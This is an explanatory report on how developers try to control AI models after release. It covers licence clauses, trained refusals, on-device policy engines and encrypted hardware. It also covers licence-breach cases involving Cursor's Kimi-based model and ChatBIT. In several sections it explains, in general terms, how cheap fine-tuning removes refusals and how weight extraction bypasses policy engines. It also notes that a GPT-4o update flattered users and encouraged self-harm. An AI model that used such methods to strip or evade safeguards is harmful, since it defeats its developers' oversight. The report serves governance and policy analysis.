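# On-device usage checks and licence clauses as controls on released AI models, and how they fare against fine-tuning and weight extraction

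## What a developer can still control after releasing a model

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that needs a program, called an inference engine, to run it. Training sets the weights, and they determine what the model does with any input, so anyone with a readable copy can run the model and change it. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), a security study of AI on personal devices, notes that developers mostly use a small set of inference engines, most of them open source. A model file taken out of one product will therefore often run in software that somebody else wrote.

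OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their best-known models on their own servers. Customers send text over the internet and get text back, so the company can monitor requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. *AI Goes Off the Grid* (Sokhansanj, 2025) explains why many people would rather run a model themselves. A hospital or law firm can keep its confidential files on site, the model works without an internet connection, and no supplier can raise the price or withdraw the service. Each of these advantages also reduces the supplier's control over how people use the model.

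An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whatever its licence says about use. An on-device model is one that runs on the user's own phone or computer, whether or not the user can read its weights. The categories overlap. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model to a laptop is running an on-device model, but a manufacturer can also ship a model in protected form, so that the phone's owner uses it every day and never sees the file. (Apple's on-device model, with its checks on use, belongs to this family.)

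Releasing a model's weights is hard to reverse. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the copies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, likewise says that developers permanently lose the ability to monitor use, control access and withdraw a model once the weights are out.

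### Structured access

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). Structured access means letting people use a model through a controlled interaction while withholding what they would need to rebuild it without the controls. Shevlane distinguishes use controls, which govern who may use the system and for what, from modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering or copying the system to escape the use controls. If a developer builds strict use controls into a model and then publishes its weights, those are the only controls the developer has, and any user can retrain the model to remove them.

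Shevlane points out that a model is both information, which people can read, copy and pass on, and a tool they can use. A developer who keeps the model on a server can let people use the tool without giving them the information. A developer who releases the model itself has to decide how much information to hand over, and Shevlane argues that no amount is right, because users will know either too little to run the model at all or enough to run it for any purpose. Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT is an example. Its researchers worried about offensive output, so they published the model but withheld the last piece of code needed to produce text. Some people could then do nothing with it, while others found substitute code online and had a complete, working chatbot.

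The idea has since entered policy. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a discussion of options by the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, describes a structured access regime as one that determines who may run a model, fine-tune it or use it in third-party applications.

Shevlane thought structured access was best suited to models run on servers, and called attempting it on users' own machines "an uphill struggle". But some products have to run the model on the device, since a self-driving car, for example, cannot rely on a strong connection. For those cases, Shevlane's chapter lists filters that run beside the model, software keys that expire, and weights scrambled or encrypted so that the machine's owner cannot easily read or retrain them. The chapter does not cover licences, though Shevlane acknowledges that developers could use them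 alongside these controls.

### What training and fine-tuning cost

Fine-tuning changes how a finished model behaves by training it further on a small dataset. It can undermine any limit on the model's use because it takes far less compute than the original training.

At the top end, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train, though this figure is very uncertain because xAI has published little. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year. Smaller models are far cheaper. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on the fully open model of the same name, which has 32 billion weights, reports that the work took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. The paper cites $5.576 million for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.

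Most individuals still can't fine-tune all of a model's weights. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) estimates that doing so for a model with 8 billion weights takes about 128 gigabytes of memory, far more than ordinary hardware has. The usual alternative is to train an adapter, which keeps the original weights fixed and adjusts only a small set of added ones. The standard method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds less than 1% to the number of weights, according to *ALTO* (2026). *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) explains that an adapter usually takes up a few megabytes, and that a developer can store it separately from the model and merge it in when the model runs.

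A small business can afford the hardware. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) reports training an adapter on a single workstation graphics card in under two hours for a model with 1 billion weights, and in about twelve hours for one with 14 billion. The lowest figures come from *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), which describes an experiment that needed tens of thousands of adapters. In one set, each adapter was trained on 270 questions and answers and cost between 0.6 and 2.4 US cents, on models of 1 to 8 billion weights.

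Olmo 3 cost about a hundred million times as much to train as the most expensive of those adapters. That comparison makes fine-tuning look somewhat cheaper than it is. Olmo 3 is four times the size of the largest model in the experiment, the researchers saved money by training many adapters at once, and the adapter costs exclude producing the questions and answers. The adapters also taught an easy task, which was to mention a favourite topic whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Teaching a model real medical skill would take more. But a developer's ban on medical answers usually concerns skill that the model already has, so fine-tuning only has to get the model to use it.

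### Four places for a limit

Suppose a company releases a small assistant model with a few billion weights for other firms to build into their phone apps, and wants to ban its use for medical diagnosis. Shevlane, using the same example, suggests vetting customers and turning away those who want diagnoses. That works well when the model runs on a server, but when it runs on other people's phones, the company has four places to put the ban.

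The easiest control to add is a use restriction, a licence clause that forbids stated uses. The company could write one against diagnosis in an afternoon. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found custom licences with use restrictions on 17.8% of the open-weight models it counted, and a further 3.4% were versions of Google's Gemma, which has a separate use policy. The paper also gives a reason to doubt the legal force of these clauses. Copyright requires a human author, and weights produced by a training process may not qualify, although no court has settled the matter. If they don't, the company might have to rely on contract, which binds only those who agreed to it.

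The second place for a control is the weights. The company can train the assistant to decline when somebody describes symptoms and asks what is wrong, or it can leave medical text out of the training data so the model never learns the subject. Casper and colleagues read the research so far as suggesting that leaving out a whole field of science or engineering can build a more durable safeguard into a model, but that filtering out a niche scientific topic, or data related to simpler tendencies such as toxicity, does not. However, an assistant trained without any medical text would also be useless for explaining a prescription label. A third option is a keyed model, which is altered to work properly only when the user supplies a secret key.

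The next control is a policy engine, which is software or hardware on the device that decides, for each request, whether and how the model may run or answer. Suppose a user types that they have had a rash and a fever for three days and asks for the cause. The engine first identifies which app is asking and checks that it has permission and is within its quota. It then checks the input, perhaps with fixed rules or a small classifier trained to spot medical questions. If the request passes, the engine runs the model. It also checks the output, since a harmless-looking question can draw out a diagnosis, and then shows the answer, alters it or refuses. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds filters of this kind in commercial use at four large cloud providers. A policy engine on a phone does the same job, but on a device the developer doesn't own.

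The fourth place is the hardware. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a part designed to keep code and data hidden from the machine's owner and operating system. The company could encrypt the assistant so that only this part of the chip can read it, and only alongside the approved policy engine. The chip can also provide attestation, a signed statement about which software or model it is running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes AI chips that could stop working unless they hold an unexpired cryptographic licence. The proposal relies on expiry because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and can block an order to stop. A licence would still expire if the owner blocked every message.

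### Who the limit has to stop

How well these controls work depends on what access a person has to the model. The user can only send requests. The app developer can add an adapter to the assistant but runs it inside the company's software and on its terms. The weight holder has a readable copy of the weights and can run it anywhere. Anyone can become a weight holder as soon as an open-weight model is released. With a protected on-device model, somebody first has to perform weight extraction, which means obtaining a readable copy of weights that the maker shipped in protected form.

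| Where the ban on diagnosis sits | User | App developer | Weight holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Can ask and will get an answer | Can build a diagnosis app, at the risk of a lawsuit | Can do the same in private, where the company is unlikely to find out |
| Weights (trained refusal) | Meets a refusal, though some rewordings may get past it | Can train the refusal away with an adapter | Can train the refusal away |
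| Software (policy engine) | Meets the checks on every request | Can change the model's answers, but the engine still checks them | Can run the model without the engine |
| Hardware (encrypted weights, approved software only) | Meets the same checks, which are harder to switch off | Can add only the adapters that the approved software accepts | Has already got past the lock and can use an ordinary computer |

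Ansari's ratings support most of this table. The paper scores twenty controls against adversaries with different roles and resources. It rates thirteen as adequate against a user with few resources, and none as adequate against a state that runs models on its own infrastructure. It rates output filters as inadequate against a moderately capable fine-tuner, which differs from the table's entry for the app developer because Ansari scores each control as a whole, including any part that depends on the model's own behaviour. The paper says that a separate classifier or an external policy engine can still work after the weights change, as long as the fine-tuner does not also control that software, as a weight holder does but an app developer does not. The ratings are one author's judgement (a second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five). They are also based on commercial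 cloud services, where a provider stands between the model and everyone else, which makes control easier than it is on a phone.

App developers can cause trouble without meaning any harm. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning for innocent purposes also brought out harmful behaviour. A firm that trains the assistant to sound friendlier could unknowingly weaken its refusal to diagnose. Keyed models have a related weakness. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) warns that routine fine-tuning can overwrite the protection, so the maker has to lock the model again after an update.

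### Two tests

These controls differ in whether their limits still hold after someone fine-tunes the model, and whether they hold on a copy made by extracting the weights.

A control can survive fine-tuning but not extraction, or the reverse, because fine-tuning changes only the weights, while extraction makes an exact copy of the weights and nothing else. The assistant's trained refusal is part of the weights, so an extracted copy still declines to diagnose until somebody fine-tunes it. The policy engine is separate from the weights, so it keeps checking answers however much an app developer retrains the model, but it stays on the phone when someone extracts the weights. A licence clause fits this distinction less neatly. Retraining doesn't alter its wording, and the company can draft it to cover derivative models (those made by modifying the original), but it has an effect only if the company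 can trace the copy and take its holder to court.

Combining a trained refusal with a policy engine works against an app developer who fine-tunes the model, because the engine remains after the refusal is gone. It fails against someone who extracts the weights and then fine-tunes the copy, since extraction bypasses the engine and fine-tuning removes the refusal. Protection then depends entirely on how hard the weights are to extract, and those of an open-weight model are already available.

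Passing either test is a matter of degree. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make the work laborious. Measurements of the effort needed to remove refusals from released models give some idea of how laborious it has been so far. For the company with the assistant, the relevant comparison is with a determined person's alternative, which may be as simple as downloading another model that never had the ban.

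## Licences that restrict use: Stable Diffusion, Gemma and NVIDIA

A copyright licence is permission to do something that the owner could otherwise prevent, and the owner can attach conditions. Anyone who copies a program in breach of those conditions may infringe the copyright. Licences that restrict the use of AI models follow this structure. The developer lets everyone copy, run and modify the model, but forbids certain uses and requires anyone who shares the model or a derivative to impose the same restrictions on recipients. Some licences also let the developer end the permission after a breach.

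Suppose the company with the small assistant publishes the weights under such a licence and includes diagnosis among the banned uses. A software firm downloads the assistant, fine-tunes it on hospital records and supplies the result to a clinic. The firm has to write the ban into its contract with the clinic. If the clinic diagnoses patients with the model anyway, it breaks that contract. The company might also have a claim against the clinic, depending on the wording of the licence and on some unsettled law.

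### Stable Diffusion's licence

The image generator Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022 under the *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), a licence from CompVis, the research group that developed the model. RAIL stands for responsible AI licence. According to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, CompVis adapted the text from the licence of BLOOM, a language model. In the Initiative's naming scheme, "open" means that anyone may use and share the model free of charge as long as the use restrictions still apply, and "M" means that the licence covers a model.

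An attachment to the Stable Diffusion licence lists eleven forbidden uses, including breaking any applicable law, harming minors, harassing people, and making fully automated decisions that damage somebody's legal rights. One entry rules out "medical advice and medical results interpretation", which makes more sense for BLOOM than for an image generator. The company with the assistant could copy that entry almost word for word. The RAIL Initiative suggests that anyone whose harmless use falls under an entry can ask the licensor for an exception.

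Some of these bans would be hard to build into a model. The licence forbids spreading false information only when the purpose is to harm others, and software usually cannot detect a user's purpose. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025), the most detailed critique of such terms, gives the example of a phishing email that looks exactly like an innocent one. It also reports that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice even though their makers' terms forbade it, so the written ban was the only control in those cases.

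The CompVis licence defines fine-tuning as a use of the model, and its definition of derivatives includes both modified versions and new models trained to imitate the original. Anyone who shares a derivative may choose different terms, but must include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision", pass on a copy of the licence and mark the files they changed.

The consequences of a breach are less clear. The copyright permission is perpetual and "irrevocable", and no clause ends it when a user breaks the rules. The patent permission ends only if the user sues somebody for patent infringement over the model. CompVis could still argue that the copyright permission was always "subject to" the restrictions, so a forbidden use was never allowed. US law distinguishes here between conditions and covenants, as Henderson and Lemley explain. A limit tied directly to the copyright permission is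 a condition, and breaking it can lead to an infringement suit. A covenant is a promise that the owner can enforce only as a contract.

Many models carry licences of this kind. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*, analysed the 174,163 model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that had a licence in January 2024. RAIL licences covered 41,700 of them, or 24.0%, up from 1% in September 2022. Only the permissive Apache licence was more common, at 38.1%. Another 3,566 repositories used Meta's Llama 2 licence, which also restricts use.

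These figures overstate how many developers decided to restrict use. McDuff and colleagues attribute the growth to a few popular projects and their derivatives. The largest group of RAIL models generates images from text, as Stable Diffusion does. Anyone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion and shares the result has to keep the restrictions, so one popular model can account for thousands of repositories. By downloads, RAIL licences came fourth, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

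The restrictions also vary between licences. McDuff and colleagues sorted the clauses of the best-known licences into 22 types. Nearly all of the licences forbid discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but only four of the eight they compared restrict medical advice, and only one forbids the active deployment of weapons. A developer who combines models under different licences will probably have to follow the stricter terms, which is one reason McDuff and colleagues call for standard clauses.

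### Gemma and the right to restrict use remotely

Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026), last modified in April, cover the generations before Gemma 4, which has a separate licence. These terms have the same basic parts as Stable Diffusion's licence, including the duty to pass the restrictions on, but they give Google more power after the download.

Google lists the forbidden uses in a separate document, the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which it reserves the right to change. Google may also end the agreement with anyone who breaches it. They must then delete every copy of Gemma they hold and every derivative, including any model they have fine-tuned from it.

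Both licences also seem to promise stronger control. CompVis claims the power to limit forbidden uses of the model "remotely or otherwise", to update the model electronically and to modify its output. Users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Google reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that it reasonably believes breaks its terms, and an older copy of Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* has the same wording. So does the licence of BigCode, a project that makes models for programming, as reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public collection of licence texts. The repetition suggests that drafters copied the clause as standard wording without a particular mechanism in mind.

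None of these texts describes a mechanism for remote restriction. The RAIL Initiative cites the clause as one way a licensor could respond to misuse, but does not explain how it would work. It is hard to see how anyone could remotely restrict a downloaded file of weights, because the file cannot receive instructions and the person running it chooses the inference engine. A remote restriction would need software on that person's machine that accepts commands from the licensor.

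The clause could have some effect where the licensor controls more than the weights. Google's terms also cover Gemma offered as an online service, and Google could cut off a copy running on its own servers. A company that controls the operating system, as Apple does for the on-device model covered by its developer agreement, is in an even stronger position. In such cases the clause may serve mainly as a defence, making it harder for a customer to complain about losing access.

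Two episodes show how much a developer's control over a model depends on who holds the weights. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide, according to Khawam (2026) in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Meta had far less success against unofficial copies of its Llama model in 2023. Henderson and Lemley describe how Meta sent copyright takedown requests to sites hosting the copies, then gave up as the model spread and people began to contest the requests.

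### NVIDIA's guardrail clause

NVIDIA also publishes open-weight models. Unlike the Stable Diffusion and Gemma licences, its licence for a time forbade tampering with a model's safeguards. Dated versions of the licence show that NVIDIA added this clause, softened it and then left it out of new licences.

| Date of text | Licence | Effect of disabling a guardrail | Restrictions on use |
|---|---|---|---|
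| June 2024 | Open Model License | None stated | No illegal uses, such as unlawful surveillance or harassment |
| April 2025 | Open Model License | Licence ends automatically | NVIDIA's separate "Trustworthy AI" terms |
| October 2025 | Open Model License | Licence ends automatically, unless a substantially similar guardrail is in place | NVIDIA's separate "Trustworthy AI" terms |
| December 2025 | Nemotron Open Model License | None stated | No list, only export and sanctions rules |
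| April 2026 | Open Model Agreement | None stated | No list, only export and sanctions rules |

Under NVIDIA's June 2024 licence terms, users lost their licence only if they sued somebody, claiming that the model infringed a copyright or patent. By April 2025, they also lost it if they bypassed, disabled, circumvented or reduced "the efficacy of" any technical limitation, safety guardrail, encryption, digital rights management or authentication mechanism in the model. Termination was automatic, so NVIDIA did not have to notice the breach or send a warning. It also applied whether or not the user intended any harm.

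Read literally, this clause would have applied to a lot of ordinary fine-tuning. NVIDIA defined the model to include its learnt weights, so a trained refusal could well count as a guardrail contained in the model, and even innocent fine-tuning can weaken such refusals. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which less than a dollar's worth of fine-tuning on OpenAI's customisation service removed ChatGPT's safety guardrails. A firm that trained an NVIDIA model to sound friendlier could have lost its licence without knowing and gone on selling a product it had no right to distribute.

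The clause can also be read more narrowly. Encryption and authentication are separate mechanisms that people normally bypass on purpose, and a court might interpret "safety guardrail" the same way. The clause mentions a guardrail "hyperparameter", meaning an adjustable setting, which suggests a separate component more than a tendency spread through the weights. The agreement opens by confirming that users may create and distribute derivative models, a freedom that would be of little use if most fine-tuning ended the licence. The narrower reading seems more sensible, but a cautious company lawyer could not have relied on it.

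NVIDIA's October 2025 version deals with part of the problem by letting a user who weakens a guardrail keep the licence if there is a "substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". The firm with the friendlier model could train the refusals back in, or perhaps put a filter in front of the model. NVIDIA did not define "substantially similar", so it is unclear whether a filter would qualify. The exception does little for a firm that never tests its model after fine-tuning, because that firm will not know it has a guardrail to replace.

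NVIDIA's later licences omit the guardrail clause. A separate licence for its Nemotron models, issued in December 2025, also makes the permission "irrevocable", where earlier agreements had called it "revocable". Only a copyright or patent suit ends it. NVIDIA's general agreement of April 2026 has almost the same text. These changes do not automatically apply to older models, so a model released under the October 2025 licence may still carry the guardrail clause.

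NVIDIA then moved at least some of its Nemotron models to another licence. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, released in August 2026, uses OpenMDW-1.1, and NVIDIA presents the full-precision version mainly as a starting point for customisation, including further training. The documents do not explain why NVIDIA dropped the guardrail clause, but the clause fitted poorly with that purpose because it put people who customised the model at legal risk.

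### Copyright in model weights

All of these licences are written on the assumption that the developer has rights in the weights. Henderson and Lemley argue that the developer probably has no copyright in them under US law.

The first is the requirement of a human author. The US Copyright Office compares somebody who prompts an image generator to a client instructing an artist. The user describes the picture, but the generator determines how the description is carried out, so the user is not the author of the result. Henderson and Lemley think that a developer training a model is in much the same position, because it chooses the data and the training method but an automated process sets the billions of weights.

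The second reason is that US copyright does not cover procedures, processes or methods of operation. Weights are instructions for turning an input into an output, so they look more like a process than a piece of writing.

Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, even though nobody writes it by hand, so one could argue that they should protect weights too. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of source code that a person wrote, and that weights have no such original. This answer is good for a large model trained on text scraped from the web, but weaker for a small model whose makers wrote much of the training data themselves. A developer could try to make its model memorise text that it owns, then argue that every copy of the weights contains that text. Henderson and Lemley doubt that AI companies would want to make this argument, because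 authors and publishers are using a version of it to sue them.

Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model. But that software is relatively simple and easy to replace, so licensing it would give the developer little control over the weights.

If copyright does not protect the weights, the threat to withdraw permission loses most of its force, because people do not need a copyright licence to copy them. This applies equally to Google's right to terminate and NVIDIA's automatic termination. It also weakens the common open-source requirement that people share their changes on the same terms, which works because the owner can otherwise sue for infringement.

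### Contracts and people further down the chain

Without copyright, the developer would have to rely mainly on contract, and would first have to show that the user agreed to the terms. Henderson and Lemley report that US courts generally enforce terms that a user accepted by clicking a box. According to a 2025 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, terms that merely appear on a website do not bind visitors, and a notice beside a sign-in button falls between these two cases.

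People who download Llama or Stable Diffusion from the official pages must now click to accept the terms. But users regularly re-upload models elsewhere with the terms changed or missing, and anyone who downloads those copies may not have agreed to any terms. Copyright would still bind them, because it applies to everyone and not only to the parties to a contract.

This creates a gap in the chain from the company to the clinic. Suppose the software firm posts its fine-tuned assistant online without the ban on diagnosis, and a stranger downloads it and builds a diagnosis app. The company can accuse the firm of breaking its promise to pass on the terms, but it has no clear claim against the stranger. Google tries to close the gap by defining Gemma to include weights from any source and by treating use as acceptance of the terms. This looks a lot like the kind of agreement that courts refuse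 to enforce against somebody who never saw the terms.

A valid contract can still fail because of preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims equivalent to copyright claims. The rule can apply even to material that has no copyright protection. Otherwise, a company could use a contract to regain control over something Congress had deliberately left free for anyone to use.

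American courts disagree about how far copyright law preempts contract claims. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, and many courts have followed it. The Second Circuit took a stricter view of such claims in 2022, when the lyrics site Genius accused Google of breaching its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim duplicated the control over copying that copyright law gives to the owner. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, rejected X's attempt to stop Bright Data from collecting public posts. X did not own its users' posts, and he thought that enforcing its terms would create a private copyright system that conflicted with federal copyright law.

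A ban on diagnosis would probably fare better under these rules than most AI terms. Henderson and Lemley expect clauses against building competing models to fare worst, because those clauses are about controlling copies. A ban on unauthorised professional advice has more to do with public safety, and they say such restrictions should survive unless the company is using them to disguise a commercial restriction. They add that these bans could still fail if other courts adopt Judge Alsup's reasoning.

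Two other federal laws probably do not protect a model's safeguards. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to break the technical locks on copyrighted works, but in 2024 the Copyright Office took the position that getting around a model's guardrails, including by fine-tuning, does not count as breaking such a lock. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes hacking, and some scholars have suggested that it could apply to somebody who removes a model's safeguards. Henderson and Lemley doubt this, because a person with the weights already has access to the entire model. They also doubt that the Act covers users who remove an image filter like the one that came with Stable Diffusion. With its guardrail clause, NVIDIA was therefore trying to create by contract a protection that neither law seems to provide.

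### Deterrence without lawsuits

Defenders of responsible-AI licences put less weight on winning in court. McDuff and colleagues, writing before *The Mirage* appeared, say that a licensor can seek an injunction (a court order to stop) or damages. But they argue that the restrictions also deter misuse without aggressive enforcement, because companies have legal teams to make sure they comply with the terms they accept.

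They also see licences as a stopgap until legislation catches up. A law has to set general rules, but a developer can write a licence around the known weaknesses of its own model. For example, a translation system that makes frequent mistakes may be fine for leisure but dangerous for medical documents, and its licence can restrict use accordingly. The RAIL Initiative likewise describes its restrictions as a deterrent, though it leaves enforcement to each licensor and warns that including the restrictions may not be enough.

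Legal advice to companies gives the deterrence argument some support. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley, lists the licence as the first legal issue to consider, ahead of copyright and regulation. Cooley tells clients to check for acceptable-use restrictions before deploying an open-weight model, and to trace the licensing history of any weights that somebody else has modified. A clinic with a legal department would probably notice a ban on diagnosis and take it seriously, even if the ban might not hold up in court.

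In his essay *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), Kyle Mitchell accepts that a credible legal threat can be a surprisingly effective deterrent, but only for people who read the terms and could be held to account. He adds that no licence can restore all the control a developer gives up by releasing a model.

The history of Stable Diffusion fits this view. Henderson and Lemley note that the licences of open image generators almost universally prohibit sexual images of people made without their consent, but that people have used the models to make them anyway. As of 2025, they knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms. In August 2024, San Francisco's City Attorney sued the owners of websites that made such images with modified open models, relying on California's unfair competition law rather than the licences.

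Some of these developers are among the largest companies in the world, so cost alone does not explain the lack of lawsuits. Henderson and Lemley suggest that developers may also be afraid of winning. Many AI companies collected their training data from websites whose terms forbade it, and a ruling that made such terms easier to enforce could be used against them. Losing could also hurt them, by showing everyone else that the restrictions are unenforceable. Even a successful suit might gain a developer little, because a company that gave its model away would have trouble proving a financial loss, and an injunction is useful only against someone the company can identify.

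Restrictive terms can also deter researchers. Midjourney, an online image generator, once warned users that if they knowingly infringed somebody's intellectual property and this cost the company money, it would "come find You" and collect that money. At the time, researchers were testing whether image models could reproduce copyrighted material. Midjourney removed the warning after the researchers complained that it discouraged their work.

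A statute can strengthen a licence. California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of certain AI systems to include hidden markers in the content their systems generate, and to require licensees by contract to keep this capability. If a provider learns that a licensee has disabled it, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the Act then requires the licensee to stop using the system. This statutory duty avoids some of the doubts about contract and copyright, but the provider still has to find out about the change.

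Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators than companies decide which uses of AI to forbid. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, go further, proposing to void problematic terms and penalise the cumulative use of unenforceable ones. Under such a rule, it would be risky for a developer to keep a legally doubtful ban in its licence just for its deterrent effect.

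## Finding licence breaches after fine-tuning: Kimi K2.5 in Cursor and Llama in ChatBIT

A developer has to discover a licence breach before it can enforce the licence. Fine-tuning makes this harder, because the new model behaves differently and usually has a new name. The House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) warn, in a report to the US Congress on Chinese models, that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. One of their case studies is Cursor, a coding tool whose maker built its main model on a Chinese one and at first did not tell customers.

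### Kimi K2.5 in Cursor

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a "Modified MIT License". The ordinary MIT licence lets people do almost anything with software, provided they keep the copyright notice and licence text with every copy. Moonshot added one condition, which appears in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*. A commercial product that runs on the model or a derivative must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2 in its user interface if it has over 100 million users a month or earns over $20 million a month. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, had the same condition with the name changed to Kimi K2.5, according to the licence text quoted in *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, an online discussion of the release.

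This clause doesn't forbid any use of the model, and a breach should be much easier to spot than a breach of a ban on medical diagnosis. Anyone can look at a product's screen, and a large company's revenue is often public, but it is difficult to find out which model the product runs on.

In March 2026 Cursor, owned by the American company Anysphere, launched a model named Composer 2. VentureBeat reports that Cursor advertised it as "frontier-level coding intelligence" and did not mention Kimi in the announcement. Within hours, a developer who posts as Fynn inspected the data the Cursor app was sending and found that the internal name of the requested model included "kimi-k2p5-rl". This is apparently short for Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. "At least rename the model ID," Fynn wrote, in a post that drew 2.6 million views. Cursor had blocked this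 kind of inspection for its previous model and quickly did the same for Composer 2.

A second piece of evidence then came from Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining. According to VibecodeHQ's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*, Du said his team had tested Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into the pieces a model processes, and found it identical to Kimi's. He called Composer 2 "almost certainly" a fine-tuned version of Kimi and publicly asked one of Cursor's founders why the company was not respecting the licence or paying fees. The tokenizer alone would not have proved this, since a company can train a new model with somebody else's tokenizer, but together with the internal name it left little doubt.

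Cursor confirmed the connection the same day, and its co-founder Aman Sanger said leaving the base model out of the announcement had been a mistake. On 20 March Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor on the launch and said Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts and trains models for others, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Du's post and one by a colleague later disappeared.

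Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model. Cursor trained it further on a large collection of text, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitate real Cursor sessions, adjusting all of the model's weights rather than adding an adapter. A Cursor executive said only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base. Moonshot's clause covers derivative works and sets no limit on how much a new developer may add, so it probably still applies to Composer 2.

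### Did Cursor break the licence?

Cursor was almost certainly above the revenue threshold. It had announced in November 2025 that its revenue had passed $1 billion a year, or more than $80 million a month. It launched Composer 2 without telling users about Kimi. If the public licence governed Cursor's use of the model, Cursor probably breached it.

Moonshot's statement suggests that a private agreement may have applied instead. A licensor can waive its own conditions, and Moonshot may have let Fireworks' customers build products without the label. But the statement does not mention the display clause, the terms of the partnership or the date of the authorisation. The Kimi K2 licence contains no exception for people who use the model through a hosting company. Du's question suggests that at least one senior person at Moonshot either did not know about the arrangement or did not think it covered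 Composer 2.

Fynn's discovery therefore showed where the model came from, but not whether Cursor had done anything wrong. Moonshot, the only party likely to sue, said publicly that it was content. VentureBeat, which had read Moonshot's statement, describes the use as commercially licensed but says Cursor may not originally have met the attribution requirement.

The publicity seems to have changed Cursor's behaviour. When Cursor announced Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it named Kimi K2.5 as the base. The later pressure has been political. In *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*, Faisal (2026) reports that Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August, told the congressional committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk.

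Moonshot rewrote its terms for Kimi K3, whose weights it released in July 2026. The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page keeps the duty to display the model's name, at the same thresholds. It also requires a company that sells access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over any twelve months, a much lower threshold than $20 million a month. The definition of selling access excludes products that only embed the model in particular features, so a coding tool like Cursor would probably need the label but not the agreement.

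K3's licence also waives both duties for internal use and for anyone who reaches the model through Moonshot's own products or its "certified inference partners". A company in Cursor's position would therefore not have to display the label if its hosting company was certified. The exception settles this question for K3 but does not apply to K2.5, for which Cursor's case left it open.

The new terms also give Moonshot an easier group to watch. Companies that host models are far fewer than companies that build products with them. Hosts also advertise the models they sell, so Moonshot would not need a technical test to find them. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Willison (2026) found seven providers offering K3 on the day of its release through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models.

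### Llama in ChatBIT

The ChatBIT case involved a banned type of use and a user whom the developer could not easily reach. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers had built this military question-answering tool on an early version of Meta's Llama with 13 billion weights. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. In a paper published that June, they described fine-tuning the model to gather and process intelligence and to support operational decisions. They trained it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a small amount for a language model. The paper did not make clear whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

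Meta's terms prohibited the use of its models for military purposes, warfare and espionage. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* lists Meta among the developers that explicitly ban weapons-related content. Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised and contrary to its policy. It also played down the importance of a single, outdated model to China's progress in AI.

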